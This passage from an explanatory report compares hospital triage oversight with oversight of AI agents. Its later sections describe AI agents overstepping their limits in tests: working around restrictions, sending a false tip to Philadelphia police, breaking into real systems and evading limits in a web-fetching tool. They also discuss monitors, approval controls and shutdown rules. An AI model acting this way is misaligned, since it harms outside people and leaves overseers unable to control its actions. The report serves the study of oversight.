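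The share of cases sent to people has to fit the number of reviewers. If a program makes 200 recommendations an hour and the only reviewer can clear 35, it can send at most about 17 per cent for review. To keep the mean delay to four minutes, the share has to be about 10 per cent. The paper proposes adjusting the error rate automatically when reviewers are busy, so that the program rules out more answers and sends fewer cases for review. This keeps the queue under control, but a patient who arrives during a surge may get no human review when the same patient would have got one on a quiet night. The hospital should record these changes so that a later reviewer can explain the difference.

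Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes a similar arrangement for an AI program that buys supplies. The program can place smaller orders itself, but a manager must approve any order of €50,000 or more. If the manager does not answer within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. In Besanson's simulations, the program never broke a strict limit that the software could test exactly. A doctor's prognosis is harder to test than an amount of money.

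Refusing by default is sensible for a purchase, since the company can usually order again tomorrow, but it would be dangerous for a patient who cannot breathe. If one manager had to review 30 orders an hour, about 41 per cent would take longer than ten minutes, based on the figures in the queue table. Somewhat fewer would miss the deadline in practice, because refused orders would leave the queue. Many orders would still be refused only because the manager was busy.

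At worst, a rule set in advance can cause the same mistake in every case. New York's time trials would have repeatedly misjudged COVID-19 patients who recovered slowly, and a reviewer who saw only the exceptions might never have noticed.

### Acting first, with a deadline for review

Provisional action lets treatment start without waiting for review. In the first example, one recommendation in ten is wrong, so acting first does less harm than waiting unless a minute of wrong treatment is more than ten times as harmful as a minute of delay. This assumes that staff can fully reverse the treatment and that the reviewer is as good at finding errors after treatment starts as before.

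Besanson defines an action's reversibility window as the time people have to undo it before the costs of doing so grow. If the average wait for a reviewer is longer than this window, the review is too slow to work, and the company must hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or stop the system from taking that kind of action. Even if the average is within the window, some reviews can still come too late. At 20 cases an hour, the average is four minutes, but 8 per cent of cases would miss a ten-minute window.

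Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens if the deadline passes without a review. If a security program blocks a server's outside connections and no engineer reviews the block within ten minutes, lifting it may let an intruder back in, while keeping it may stop customers from paying. Hospitals have the same problem with temporary ventilation. If the triage officer misses the 90-minute target, the patient presumably stays on the ventilator, and the delay harms whoever needs it next.

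*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total time reviewers spend in each period, for example at 100 hours a week, so that they never have to rush. Work beyond the cap stays in a backlog. The cap keeps each review thorough and suits documents that can wait until next week, but an urgent case may be past help by the time reviewers reach it.

### An on-call reviewer for school gun alerts

American schools use on-call reviewers to check AI systems that look for guns in security camera footage. When software from one company, VOLT, flags a possible danger, a trained employee watches a few seconds of video from before and after the event and decides whether to alert the school or the authorities (Education Week, 2025). A competitor, Omnilert, offers a similar service, though schools can choose to check its alerts themselves. A school would struggle to pay someone to wait for alerts around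 the clock, but a company can share its reviewers among hundreds of schools.

The best figures come from Baltimore County, Maryland, which connected Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the findings of the state's inspector general for education. Omnilert's monitoring process filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software had flagged. Of the alerts that the county's schools received over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police. At these rates, of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require notifying the police. The service cost $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student.

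The reviewers saved schools from a huge number of false alarms. The figures do not show how many real guns they dismissed, so f is unknown, and a reviewer could reach 96 per cent by dismissing almost everything. Dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths, which is far worse than a false alarm, so reviewers have good reason to forward doubtful images. That may partly explain why so few of the forwarded alerts needed the police. Some forwarded alerts also involved replica weapons, which a school would want to know about.

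On 20 October 2025, armed police responded to an AI gun alert in Baltimore County even though a check on the alert had worked. Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was eating crisps outside with friends after football practice when the software flagged a gun. Omnilert's staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gives the times of what followed.

| Time | Event |
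|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Four students allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that the principal had not acknowledged the cancellation and had sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert. The inspector general found that someone who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could miss the cancellation message.

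The review took about two minutes and ended 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, so a faster reviewer would have made no difference. The principal had apparently received the alert only for information, but it included a picture and no reliable sign that someone had already decided the case. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, says these systems break down when schools use detection without "human verification and follow-through". At Kenwood, people had verified the alert, but the follow-through was missing.

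About a week later, the district announced that it would retrain staff, according to The Baltimore Banner. Training may help, but people in a hurry will still act on the picture in front of them. It would be safer if a cancellation replaced the alert on every screen and anyone responding to an alert had to check its current status before calling the police. Hospitals face the same danger if a committee overturns a triage decision and the ward still has the old one.

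An on-call reviewer also sees only what the software flags. Another lawsuit alleges that Omnilert failed to detect the handgun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. No court has established this, but if it is true, the company's reviewers could not have helped, because they would have had no image to check.

### Auditing a sample

Sampled audit adds no delay and can cover any number of cases, because the reviewer chooses how many to examine. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for deciding when audits justify skipping review before action. Reviewers need about 3 ÷ q audits in a row without an error, where q is the acceptable error rate. That is about 300 audits for a rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

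The 3 comes from the usual 95 per cent confidence standard. If a system is wrong with probability q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3 ÷ q. In the paper's experiment, 140 briefs without an error put the error rate below 2.1 per cent. That limit is too low because the briefs came from only 20 sets of source material, and an error in one set could affect several briefs. Hospital audits have the same weakness if most of the sampled patients come from one ward or one week.

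The rule requires many audits for the errors that matter most. If a security program makes one disastrous mistake in 10,000 alerts, reviewers would need about 30,000 clean audits to show that its rate was that low. The calculation also applies only to the system and the kind of case that the reviewers examined. After a software update or the arrival of a new disease, the old audits would be weak evidence about current errors. A hospital could then go back to approving every case for a while, if it had kept enough trained reviewers.

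### Whether an advance rule is still oversight

When people approve a rule in advance, it's possible that nobody judges the individual case, and some would say this is no longer human oversight. Several participants in the Washington simulation felt this way about triage. In *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, an emergency doctor objected to drawing lots between patients in the same category, saying "We need humans to make this decision because it's that important." A nurse and ethicist disliked relying on facts that someone else had selected, which felt like violating a clinician's basic duty to gather the relevant information.

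Others were relieved that people with more time had already done the hardest thinking. One doctor could not imagine sitting down during a crisis to work out who should get what. Another emergency doctor had more confidence in the patient form because 70 to 100 doctors from different specialties had helped develop it. This supports advance rules only if the people who write them have different kinds of knowledge.

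Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a much stronger case for advance judgement in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after hearing that a threat may involve one. They can look for clues, such as how it moves and whether it behaves unusually for the area. Santoro argues that if these clues are consistent enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect one frightened, tired person to do better.

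Any system also has to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders should set that balance beforehand, through military doctrine and rules of engagement, because soldiers under pressure will set it inconsistently. People would still watch the system for signs that it was failing in general, but they would not be the main safeguard against individual errors.

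His argument is convincing when the person has only the information the system has, and in one passage he limits it to such cases. It is weaker for a nurse who can look at the patient, because she may notice something that no planner could have put into the program. The pandemic evidence on new situations is mixed. New York's rule suited COVID-19 badly, but some doctors' early judgements about older patients were also wrong.

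Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. By this definition, writing a good rule can count as oversight only if people then watch its results and correct it.

The law may require more. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Besanson quotes it, requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system "in any particular situation". A rule that nobody could set aside for one patient would not meet that standard, however carefully experts had written it. The US Defense Department's looser directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify when people should exercise that judgement.

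Organisations may also use advance approval to avoid blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's 2022 argument that people often cannot do the checking that policies assign to them, and that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Green wanted institutions to become the main overseers. But an institution can also approve a bad rule and then point to the approval when someone is harmed. Santoro would hold everyone in the chain responsible according to what they did, so an engineer who ignored a known fault would face worse consequences than one who made an honest mistake.

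Setting a rule in advance can therefore still be a form of human oversight, but only if someone has the power and information to change the rule while it is in use. In an emergency, that person has to look at the results often. The simulated ventilator crisis in New York City lasted about 15 days, so a committee that met once a month might not have seen the first results until the crisis was over.

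## AI agents that act before anyone reviews them

Correcting a rule while it is in use helps only if the system follows the rule. That is less certain with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions one after another. The security program in the earlier examples recommended disconnecting a server and left the decision to an engineer. An agent with the same job might block the connections, search other machines for the intruder and reset everyone's passwords before the engineer had read the first message.

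In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several reports of agents taking unauthorised actions on real websites and computers. Nearly all of these incidents happened during tests.

### How an agent differs from a triage score

An AI agent works towards a result, and when one method fails it usually tries another. This makes agents useful, but it can also lead them to bypass a limit that someone set on purpose. Anthropic calls this "persistence", where a model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A SOFA score can be wrong, for example when a blood test is missing, but its formula has no goal and so cannot try another way to get the patient a ventilator.

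An AI agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, whereas recalculating a triage score should give the same answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A reviewer who checked one run at random would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

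Patients also arrive slowly compared with an agent's actions. The simulated ventilator crisis in New York City involved 674 patients in about 15 days. If a company ran 1,000 copies of an agent and each took one step a minute, together they would take 60,000 steps an hour. If a person needed 102 seconds to check each step, the company would need about 1,700 reviewers working without a break. Checking only finished tasks would take less reviewer time, but a single bad step is easy to miss in a long record. If one step in 1,000 exceeds the agent's permissions, about 18 per cent of 200-step tasks will contain at least one such step.

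The last calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of the same model share the same flaws. If one copy works around an obstacle, others that meet it may well do the same. New York's time trials had a similar weakness, but a doctor or nurse would have had to carry out each withdrawal and could have objected.

### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

On 18 July 2026, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form, indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

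CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so detection accounted for most of the delay. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to detectives, so it misled none of them. A spam filter, which was not part of Anthropic's oversight, was the only check that worked in time.

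The best safeguard would have been to require a reviewer's approval before the model sent the form. Waiting even a day for approval during a test would have harmed no one, and a false tip is hard to take back once a detective has acted on it. A reviewer could have recognised the problem in seconds, because no test needs a made-up tip about a real murder.

An automatic stop that blocked any form addressed to the police could have done the same job without a reviewer. Such a stop has to work even if the agent does not cooperate. In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step.

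Anthropic's audit reached this case late. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that in July the company began reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models did. It started with cybersecurity tests, where the most serious incidents were likely to be, and only later looked for milder ones. That order was sensible, but because the search was very large, it delayed the discovery of a false tip in a murder case. A narrow daily check for forms sent to police or government sites might have found the tip the next morning. The check could not have prevented the tip, but the police could have been warned within a day or two.

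### The rest of the October report

Anthropic described the form submissions and three other kinds of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It did not assign a form of review to each kind, so the second column below is inferred from the hospital plans.

| What Claude models did | Review that fits best |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | An automatic block, since no ordinary task justifies it |
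| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A person's approval before the form goes out |
| Reached data that required an access token or a fee | An automatic block, after which the agent reports that it could not finish |
| Got around limits in the tool it used to fetch webpages | Limits enforced outside the agent, and a prompt audit of attempts to avoid them |

Some of the websites where Claude took unintended actions belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

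Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the behaviour is rare or whether it becomes rarer after Anthropic changes its training.

### Incidents found months later

More serious cases had come to light over the summer. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Although people had made the first mistake, Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the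 systems were real and carried on recklessly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

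Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have done this alone, because reviewing the flagged transcripts at 102 seconds each would have taken one person about 130 years of full-time work.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so the audit came too late to protect the organisation involved. It was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records. Preparing them for an outsider also exposed a gap in the company's own search. The value of using Claude to review Claude is harder to assess, because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, which made the transcripts easier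 to rely on. An audit of an agent that did hide its actions would need records from another source, such as the logs of the network it used.

### Approval settings in coding agents

Many people already supervise agents that write and run software on their computers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, normally needs the user's approval before it changes a file or runs a command that could have side effects. The user can approve the action once, approve all similar actions, or switch to a setting that requires approval less often or never.

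In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and warned that people stop paying close attention after many of them. The figure does not show how many users approved without reading, because careful readers would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Planting some requests that users ought to refuse would show whether they were reading carefully.

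Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work well when a mistake damages only a backed-up file, but it would not have stopped the police tip unless someone had been watching at that moment.

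In auto mode, a second AI model handles many of the approvals and blocks actions that appear to go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real examples of an agent overreaching. It does not get tired and adds little delay. But it has many chances to miss something when an agent takes thousands of steps, so the most harmful actions still need a person's review or a fixed limit.

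### Microsoft's draft code and Anthropic's blocker

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

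The second requirement targets persistence. A model that followed it would have reported that it could not reach the data without paying the fee, and left the task unfinished. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) notes that the company asked for feedback, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Like most of the ventilator plans, the code is a statement of intent, and there is no evidence yet of how well a model would follow it under pressure.

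Failing safely is also harder in an emergency than in a test. If a security agent stops at the first restriction it reaches, an intruder may keep copying files. The agent needs someone to hand the problem to, as doctors using ASPR TRACIE's template can call two senior colleagues when the guidance does not cover their case.

Anthropic has added a control that does not rely on the agent to stop itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the new monitoring works reliably. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the October report, but it already knew about those cases,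 so this is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

### Triage devices that work for agents

Four parts of the hospital plans carry over fairly well, though each needs something that hospitals could take for granted.

| Device | Use with an agent | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger based on consequences | The agent can read a public page freely but needs approval to contact the police or delete records | A control outside the agent that decides which level an action belongs to |
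| A safe temporary state | The agent saves a draft without sending it, or blocks a server's outside connections without shutting the server down | A pause that does little harm, and a person who will respond |
| An independent reviewer | A separate program checks actions as they happen, and an outside organisation examines serious incidents | Access to the full record, and different blind spots from the agent's |
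| Complete records | Investigators can reconstruct every action and warn the people affected | Logs that the agent cannot alter, and someone who searches them promptly |

Basing the trigger on consequences also makes the number of reviews manageable. If only one step in 10,000 needed approval, the company with 1,000 agents would have six requests an hour, which one person could handle. However, the control could put a harmful step in the wrong level, because a web form that orders a sandwich looks much like one that reports a murder.

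Other triage procedures depend on a slow process and on people who follow instructions. New York reassesses a patient 48 hours after ventilation starts, and an agent taking one step a minute would take 2,880 steps in that time. A real-time appeal requires the affected person, or someone acting for them, to learn of the decision before anyone carries it out, but Philadelphia's police did not know that an AI model had contacted them. Withdrawing a ventilator also depends on staff complying with the triage team's decision. An agent's operator needs to be able to cut off its access whether or not the agent complies, and to do so for every copy at once, because the other copies may be about to make the same mistake.
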